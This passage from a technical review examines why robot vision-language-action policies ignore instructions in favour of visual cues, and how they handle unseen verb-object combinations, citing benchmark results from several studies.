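On a real two-armed robot, scrubbing raised SmolVLA's success rate with swapped pairings from 47.5% to 92.5% when the cues were a coloured cup and a blue towel. For a version of SmolVLA with an older vision-language model, the rate rose from 0% to 100%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Scrubbing does not remove the task from the visual features, since a simple classifier could still identify it after training. Gerigk and colleagues think the policy comes to rely on the sentence because the visual features keep changing during training while the sentence stays the same. They also tried directly penalising attention to the image. By their measure, this gave language more than 90% of the influence over π0's choice of task, but π0 still took the viewpoint shortcut in 68% of swapped trials.

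Gerigk and colleagues chose the weight w separately for each policy and simulated test, partly by looking at success on swapped pairings. As with the VQA-CP results, the reported gains may therefore be somewhat too high. A laboratory that doesn't know which cue its policy has learned couldn't tune the weight this way. The method also needs task labels, and the researchers tested it only on pairs of tasks.

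Scrubbing could be more likely to remove visual information that the policy needs when the dataset is larger. For example, if carrots appear in only one task, scrubbing would penalise the policy for recognising them.

### Generating the policy from the instruction

Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DISC*, separate the instruction from the image more completely. One network, a hypernetwork, receives only the sentence and outputs the weights of a small second network. The second network receives only the camera image and the robot's joint readings, and it controls the robot:

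θ = H(ℓ), a = π(v; θ).

The hypernetwork makes a rough first version of the weights θ and then corrects it in several learned steps. It does this once per instruction, so the robot needs to run only the small network while it moves.

This design can still produce a policy that infers the task from the scene, although Ren and colleagues describe it as a structural guarantee against such policies. The hypernetwork could output the same weights for every sentence, which would make the small network an ordinary image-only policy. With one task per scene, such a policy could have the same training loss as one that follows instructions. The small network has only about 0.74 million generated weights, so a single set may not be able to perform many tasks well. Training may therefore favor different weights for different sentences, but this effect comes from limited capacity and depends on the number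 of tasks.

On LIBERO-90, DISC succeeded in 94.3% of trials without robot pretraining. The best conventional policy trained from scratch reached 86.6%, and the pretrained π0.5 reached 95.7%. DISC had its largest advantage over π0.5 on "turn on the stove and put the frying pan on it", where it succeeded in 92% and 96% of trials in two kitchens, compared with 30% and 60% for π0.5. π0.5 tended to move the pan without turning on the stove, which is a separate task in the same scene. However, π0.5 was much better at some precise placements, such as putting a book in the front compartment of a holder.

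The real-robot test had three objects and three containers, all in view, giving nine tasks. DISC succeeded in 86.4% of trials and Octo, retrained from scratch, in 78.5%. An image-only policy could match only one request in nine, so both used the instruction. But the training data also had all nine tasks in the same scene, so the test does not show how DISC would perform if trained on data with a scene–task correlation. Ren and colleagues attribute Octo's failures to such a correlation. But they also report that Octo often reached the right location with its gripper at the wrong angle, which looks more like a problem with movement.

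### LIBERO-PRO and RoboFollow

These methods were mostly evaluated on different tests, but Xu and colleagues compared three policies on LIBERO-PRO, a harder version of LIBERO. One set of trials swaps the positions of objects and keeps the instruction. Another keeps the scene and changes the object requested in the instruction. The table gives each policy's results, averaged over the four suites.

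| Policy | Objects moved | Different object requested | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% | 11% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% | 14% |
| APT, vision-language model not fine-tuned | 20% | 18% | 19% |
| APT, best version | 27% | 28% | 27% |

LangForce did much better than π0.5 when the instruction changed and worse when the objects moved. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce relies so heavily on the instruction that it neglects the layout. This would fit the "instruction shortcut" in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, where a policy responds to a familiar sentence by repeating a familiar movement. A method that weakens the link between scene and task may therefore make a policy more prone to this shortcut.

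APT's lead comes largely from the Spatial suite, where it scored 62% on both kinds of change. It scored between 10% and 24% in the other suites. Without Spatial, the averages are 16% for APT, 11% for π0.5 and 9% for LangForce. The three policies also differ in their pretraining data and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method.

*RoboFollow* tests LangForce in scenes that already have many tasks. It also tests classifier-free guidance, which needs no special recordings. This technique computes an action with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference:

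guided action = action without ℓ + g × (action with ℓ − action without ℓ).

With g = 1, this is the normal action. Larger values should give the instruction more weight. The table shows intent scores after training on the 16 tasks of Scene 2, which differ in action and in object colour, size and shape. LangForce uses the same vision-language model and type of action expert as Qwen-GR00T, so those two rows can be compared directly.

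| Policy | As in training | Layout changed | Words recombined | Both changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.6% | 75.7% | 37.8% | 45.8% |
| π0.5, guidance 1.2 | 55.9% | 50.4% | 31.2% | 31.2% |
| π0.5, guidance 1.5 | 43.6% | 37.8% | 28.6% | 24.6% |
| Qwen-GR00T | 67.9% | 6.3% | 31.1% | 14.8% |
| LangForce | 65.1% | 6.3% | 18.6% | 0.0% |

Guidance lowered every score, even under training conditions. *RoboFollow* explains that without an instruction the policy has to guess among many tasks, so the difference between its actions with and without the instruction is mostly noise. LangForce did no better than Qwen-GR00T on any of the four tests. A stronger vision-language model and extra training on questions about images did not close the gap either.

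With 16 tasks in the scene, the visual shortcut that LangForce was designed to remove was already weak, so these results do not show that it fails at that purpose. The remaining difficulty is working out which object a new combination of words describes, and none of LangForce's training terms directly trains the model to do that.

### Where the gains can come from

If each scene in a dataset has exactly one task, the recordings do not show what the robot should do there when given another task. No training objective can extract that information from them. But all these methods improved at least some results, so the information must have come from another source.

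One source is variety within scenes. BayesVLA and APT did well on the pick-and-place benchmark, where the target is one of four objects chosen at random. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* trained a classifier to predict the instruction from a random frame of this dataset and found a remaining uncertainty of only 0.072. That average includes frames in which the robot's movement already reveals the task, so the opening frames can still give a method plenty to learn from. On LIBERO, the same measure was nearly zero, and BayesVLA reached only 10% when asked for a different object in the Object suite, which the paper attributes to the limited variety of instructions.

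Other information comes from comparing scenes. In Gerigk and colleagues' background test, each background had only one task, but the dataset as a whole showed the robot how to reach both mats, so scrubbing only had to make the policy choose between two movements it already knew. Scrubbing could not have taught the robot to use a third mat that wasn't in any recording.

Pretrained models can supply some of what the recordings lack. CAST gets its alternative tasks from Gemini, and for robot arms it gets the actions from a policy that already follows commands. A navigation policy trained on the same CAST data without using a pretrained vision-language model could follow simple requests but had trouble with complex ones. Similarly, APT did much worse with new objects when Xu and colleagues left out the large robot datasets and used two-stage training only on the benchmark's own data.

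Lian and colleagues call recording more ambiguous scenes the "fundamental solution" and present LangForce as a way to use existing data better. Nobody seems to have compared the two options with equal resources. A laboratory could start with 1,000 demonstrations that have one task per scene, then record 50 more that show a second task in some of those scenes. It could train an ordinary policy on all 1,050 and train policies with LangForce, APT and scrubbing on the original 1,000. It would then test all the policies in scenes where nobody recorded a second task, with the objects moved in half of the trials. If the 50 recordings helped as much as the best training method, most laboratories would probably do better to spend an extra half hour recording such demonstrations.

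## Verb and object combinations absent from the training data

Even a laboratory that records several tasks in every scene will not record every action with every object, and users will ask for some of the missing combinations. To test policies on these, researchers hold out some verb-object pairs from training but keep each verb and each object in other pairs. A policy that has learned what "move" and "banana" mean should be able to move a banana even if operators only picked bananas up in the training demonstrations.

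### A small grid

The grid below combines three verbs with three objects. The policy trains on six of the nine combinations, and two others are held out for the test. The ninth is impossible because a banana already lies flat.

| | Can | Sponge | Banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | trained | trained | trained |
| Move | trained | trained | held out |
| Knock over | trained | held out | impossible |

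Every verb and every object occurs in training, so a word count would show no gap. But the verb is not equally useful in every column. Once a policy knows which object is the target, the most that the verb can add about the action is

I(a; verb | v, object) ≤ H(verb | object).

If each trained cell has the same number of demonstrations, the right side is 1.58 bits for the can, 1 bit for the sponge and 0 bits for the banana. A policy that picks up the banana regardless of the verb can therefore reach the same training loss as one that uses the verb. The average over the six cells is 1.13 bits, which hides the zero for the banana.

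Scene entropy doesn't reveal the missing combinations either. If all three objects are on one counter and the six tasks are equally common, the scene entropy is 2.58 bits. The policy therefore has to use the instruction, but for the banana it needs only the noun.

Wanna and colleagues tabulated which verbs take which objects in RT-1's data and found that "pick" often goes with the banana but "move" never does. "Knock" goes mostly with cans, although a robot could also knock over an upright sponge. They attribute some gaps in robot datasets to what grippers can do and consider others artificial.

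Their table covers only direct objects. In "move sponge near orange", the orange is a landmark, and a banana could be one too. A banana therefore determines the verb when it is the direct object, but not necessarily when it is only in view.

### Early tests on robots

Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) ran one of the first large tests on real robots, reported in *BC-Z*. They collected 25,877 demonstrations of 100 tasks, 21 with one set of objects and 79 with another. Most of the held-out tasks mixed the two sets, so the robot faced objects that had not appeared together in training or had to use a skill on an object from the other set.

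The paper's main result is 44% success on 24 unseen tasks. This figure excludes four tasks that the policy never completed and comes from the easier condition, with one distracting object on the table. Across all 28 listed tasks, average success was 38% with one distractor and 32% with four or five. The next table averages the published results by skill.

| Skill | Held-out tasks | One distractor | Four or five distractors |
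|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 14 | 43% | 42% |
| Grasp | 6 | 43% | 38% |
| Push | 3 | 47% | 18% |
| Wipe | 4 | 18% | 3% |
| Drag | 1 | 0% | 14% |

Half of the tasks are pick-and-place, where the new element is usually the pairing of object and container. The pushing, wiping and dragging tasks test verbs better, and the robot performed poorly on most of them when the table was cluttered.

Jang and colleagues think control limited the policy more than language did. It usually moved towards the right objects, then failed to close the gripper or let go, or narrowly missed. They also found that on familiar tasks the policy did about as well with sentences (40%) as with arbitrary task identifiers (42%). That comparison is weaker evidence, because the policy may have used the familiar sentences as mere labels too.

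RT-1 did better, succeeding in 97% of trials with familiar instructions and 76% with new combinations of familiar skills and objects, according to Brohan and colleagues. The 76% average depends on which combinations the testers hold out. A held-out combination should be easier than "move the banana" if its object, like the can, appears with many other verbs in the training data.

### What helps a network apply a known verb to a new object

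*Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) tests a simulated agent on verb and object combinations absent from its training. The agent learned from rewards, not from demonstrations. In a room with two objects, it learned to find every object in a set but to lift only some of them. It then lifted the others on request with near-perfect accuracy. In a similar test, it put objects on a bed or a tray with over 90% accuracy, although in training it had only lifted those objects.

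Like the banana, each withheld object had occurred with only one of the two verbs. But the other objects had occurred with both, so the agent had to use the verb to determine what to do with them, and it then did the same with the withheld objects. It also needed no new motion because, as Hill and colleagues point out, lifting in their simulator does not depend on an object's shape.

Variety made a large difference. When the agent practised putting with only three objects, its accuracy on seven others was 63%. In a flat version of the room seen from above, accuracy was 40%, rising to 60% when the view was centred on the agent. Negation was harder. Hill and colleagues trained the agent on instructions such as to find something that is not a box, then tested it on objects it had never seen negated. After training with six negated objects, its accuracy was 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing,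 so it tended to go to the object it was supposed to avoid. Accuracy was 60% with 40 negated objects and 78% with 100.

In *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action*, Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues (2024) trained a network on recordings of a real robot arm and varied the share of verb–noun combinations included in training. The five nouns were the colours of identical cubes, and the eight verbs were grasping, moving in four directions, and stacking on a green, blue or yellow cube. The network trained on 80%, 60% or 40% of the 40 combinations, and the researchers repeated the experiment with totals of 30, 15 and nine possible combinations.

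With the two larger grids, the network handled new combinations well after training on 60% of the possible combinations. After training on about 40%, it did poorly at every grid size. Larger grids gave better results, but they also supplied more training combinations, so the experiment does not separate the effect of grid size from that of the number of training combinations.

The researchers compared the images and joint angles that the network planned with the correct ones. No robot carried out the plans, so these results are not success rates. With 80% of the largest grid, the average image error was 0.025 for new combinations and 0.020 for familiar instructions with the cubes in new places. This small difference may hide outright failures, because when the network failed, it usually planned a sound movement for the wrong cube or the wrong action, and such a plan still resembles the correct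 one in most respects.

### Three sources of the gap

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, split the gap between training and test performance into three parts. Let lᵢ be one part of the instruction, such as the verb, and l₋ᵢ the other parts. Let z be what the robot observes, including the state of its arm. Write p for probabilities in the training data and q for probabilities in the test. If the loss always lies between 0 and M, the average test loss differs from the average training loss by at most M × (A + B + C), where

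- A = ‖q(lᵢ) − p(lᵢ)‖, the change in how often each verb occurs
- B = the average of ‖q(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ) − p(l₋ᵢ | lᵢ)‖, the change in what accompanies each verb
- C = the average of ‖q(z, a | l) − p(z, a | l)‖, the change in situations and actions under the same full instruction.

The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences in probability. The averages use the training frequencies.

Suppose there are four verbs and four objects. Training pairs each verb with a different object, and the test covers all 16 combinations equally. Each verb makes up a quarter of both sets, so A is 0. For any given verb, one object has probability 1 in training, while all four have probability 1/4 in the test, so B is 3/4 + 3 × 1/4, or 1.5. If the familiar tasks look the same in the test as in training, C is 0.

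The bound is then 1.5M, which is too loose to be useful because a loss between 0 and M cannot change by more than M. A standard refinement halves the bound to 0.75M, but this means only that the policy might fail completely on the 12 of 16 combinations absent from its training data.

The bound also doesn't show which combinations to record. In Wang and colleagues' main task, a simulated robot puts one of four objects into one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons, which gives 64 combinations. One could choose 16 that include every pair of choices, or 16 in which the button always matches the container. B is 1.5 for both sets, although the second omits 12 of the 16 container–button pairs. The three parts are a useful checklist, but advice on which combinations to cover has to come from the experiments.

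### Which combinations the training data must cover

In those experiments, the policy received numbered codes instead of words and had no pretrained language model. The codes specified objects, containers and buttons, but not verbs. The total number of demonstrations stayed constant as the number of training tasks grew.

| Training tasks, out of 64 | Loss on training tasks | Loss on held-out tasks | Success on held-out tasks |
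|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.0342 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.0066 | 0.0155 | 23.9% |
| 16 | 0.0067 | 0.0076 | 82.3% |

The training loss hardly changed, so the failures were not visible in it. Every object, container and button appeared in training, even with the smallest sets.

Policies generally did better on a held-out task when their training had included more of its three pairs: object with container, object with button, and container with button. Wang and colleagues therefore built a set of 16 tasks that contains every pair exactly once. A policy trained on this set succeeded in 78.2% of trials on held-out tasks, compared with 78.6% of trials for a policy trained on all 64 tasks.

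Covering every pair saves work only when instructions have at least three parts, such as a verb, an object and a destination. In a grid of verbs and objects, each instruction is a single pair, so covering every pair would mean recording every cell. A closer comparison for this grid is a simpler task with four objects and four containers, where success levelled off at about eight of the 16 combinations.

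A small test with human demonstrations adds little evidence because the policy barely learned the tasks. It trained on nine of the 27 tasks and succeeded in 12% of trials on those and 13% on the other 18.

Wang and colleagues also trained a policy on only four tasks, in which each object always went with one container and one button. It succeeded in 0.4% of trials on the other 60 tasks. After brief further training on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, its success rate rose to 54.7%. The higher figure does not measure generalization to new combinations, because the policy had by then seen all 64 tasks. But a policy trained from scratch with the same total budget did much worse, so the first policy must already have had most of the motor skill, and the extra demonstrations mainly taught it when to use that skill.

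Some parts of an instruction have to occur together in the training data because the right action depends on both. In one task, the robot places two objects in different containers, but the instruction names only the second object's container, so the robot must keep the first object out of it. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training tasks at 12 but reduced the number of different pairings between the first object and the forbidden container from 12 to four. The robot then succeeded less often on new combinations and put the first object in the forbidden container more often.

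The motion a verb requires often depends on the object. Opening a drawer and opening a jar take different motions, so demonstrations of opening drawers and picking up jars do not show a policy how to open a jar.

### When the verb and the object point to different tasks

If each verb has only one object in training, the verb and object in a new combination come from different training tasks. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) used such combinations in *Scale Up Strategically* to find out which word a policy follows. They fine-tuned six policies on six simulated pairs: lift the cube, grasp the sphere, push the cup, pull the car, rotate the pyramid and slide the star.

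A test instruction might be "grasp the car", with a car and a sphere of the same colour on the table. A policy that grasps the sphere has followed the verb to its usual object. A policy that pulls the car has followed the object to its usual verb, as in the banana example. Qi and colleagues count both errors and compute

dominance rate = (verb errors − object errors) / (verb errors + object errors).

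| Policy | Dominance rate | Share of these errors that followed the object |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | −9.2% | 55% |
| π0 | −16.7% | 58% |
| X-VLA | −19.0% | 60% |
| Genie Envisioner | −25.0% | 63% |
| GR00T N1.7 | −25.3% | 63% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | +16.0% | 42% |

Five of the six policies followed the object more often, though none did so overwhelmingly. The rate excludes successful trials, so a policy with ten errors in 400 trials can have the same rate as one with 300 errors.

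The scoring is also uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the videos, and its labels matched human judgments on 88.7% of a sample of 80. The prompt printed for the verb tests covers only the action the robot performed, not the object, so it is unclear how Gemini distinguished a correct grasp of the car from a mistaken grasp of the sphere.

Qi and colleagues then used a real robot to compare ways of choosing which combinations to demonstrate from a grid of four actions and four cup colours. They trained each policy on 100 demonstrations and tested it in 48 trials spread over all 16 combinations. The first pattern mainly paired one action with every colour and one colour with every action, so most colours appeared with only one action. The policy trained on this pattern succeeded in 37.5% of trials, compared with 47.9% for the policy trained on randomly chosen combinations. The researchers'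 own pattern added two diagonals of the grid to the first, so that most colours appeared with two or three actions, and the resulting policy succeeded in 66.7% of trials.

These figures include combinations from the training data. The better pattern also covers more of the grid than the first one, so its shape may not be the only reason for the gain.

Covering part of the grid can work better than covering all of it. In a similar task with buns, 100 demonstrations spread over all 16 combinations gave worse results than 100 concentrated on Qi and colleagues' pattern. Wang and colleagues found that 16 well-chosen tasks worked better than all 64 when demonstrations were scarce.

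### Skills that work separately but not together

*ATOM-Bench* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) leaves some combinations of verb and object out of its training set by design. Eight tasks per robot teach motor skills, such as pushing a cube into a marked area. Seven more teach the robot to use descriptions, such as colour, shape or position, and these typically involve picking something up. For example, the robot learns to put the triangular block in a basket. In the test, it has to push the triangular block that is to the left of the cylinder into the marked area.

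On a single-armed robot, π0.5 succeeded in 46% of trials on the motor tasks, 94% on the description tasks, and 16% on the combined tasks. Some decline is inevitable because a combined task has more ways to fail. If the parts failed independently, a task with one motor skill and two descriptions would succeed about 0.46 × 0.94², or 41%, of the time. The measured rate is well below this rough estimate.

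Wu and colleagues' own measure attributes more of the failure to combination. It gives partial credit for completed steps and computes

(average score on the parts − score on the combined task) / (1 − score on the combined task),

with negative values set to zero. The average for π0.5 on this robot is 74%. The measure overstates the problem because it compares the combined task with the average part. If two parts each succeed 80% of the time and fail independently, both succeed 64% of the time. With all-or-nothing scores, the formula would blame combination for 44% of the failures, even though combining the parts had caused no extra difficulty.

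A stricter method counts a combined instruction only if the same system has already handled each part correctly. *One Word, Different Action* (Liu, Yang and Lei, 2026) applies this method to four text-only language models that choose from lists of objects or actions. Mistral-7B followed 98% of single constraints, such as excluding an object, but only 61% of the combined instructions whose parts it had each handled correctly. The other three models scored between 82% and 100% on the second measure. A model can therefore fail to combine requirements it handles separately, even when the task involves no motion to learn.

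Xu and colleagues applied a similar check to robots. Both π0.5 and their own model, APT, succeeded in over 80% of trials on each of two tasks, storing items in a box and pick-and-place. The two models also did about equally well when given familiar instructions for the tasks one after the other. When one instruction covered both tasks, π0.5 tended to keep putting objects into the box without starting the second task.

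### Why a held-out combination fails

A robot that does not move the banana may have ignored the verb, or it may have used the verb correctly but never learned a suitable motion for a banana. With "knock over the banana", the object makes success impossible. The table shows how four checks could tell these cases apart.

| Check | Verb ignored | Motion not learned | Action impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
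| An operator tries the task by remote control | succeeds | succeeds | fails |
| A second policy trains with the combination included | usually succeeds | usually succeeds | fails |
| The tester changes only the verb | same movement | different movement, poorly executed | movement may change |
| The policy trains briefly on other missing combinations | may improve a lot | improves little | does not improve |

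The second check also shows how hard a task is for a policy trained on it. Jang and colleagues trained separate policies on four of their held-out tasks, with more than 300 demonstrations per task, and every policy scored 0%. Failure on such a task would be poor evidence that a policy had misunderstood the instruction.

For the third check, testers should record the object and the action separately. Wu and colleagues sort failures into motor errors, wrong objects, violated constraints, safety stops and timeouts, but they have no category for performing the wrong action on the right object. A robot that picked up the triangular block instead of pushing it would presumably count as a motor error, even though it had ignored the verb.

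When a policy makes the same movement despite a changed instruction, the reason can still be unclear, because a policy that cannot move a banana might pick it up instead. *RoboFollow* avoids this problem by recombining words only into tasks whose movements occur in training. Another solution is to use objects of the same shape. For example, a laboratory could train a policy to pick up a red can, a blue can and a banana, but to move only the red can. Moving the blue can requires no new motion, so if the policy picks it up when instructed to move it, the policy has probably learned the verb only in combination with particular objects. If it moves the blue can but not the banana, the banana's shape is the more likely cause, and a few demonstrations of moving other long, curved objects might be enough to correct the failure.
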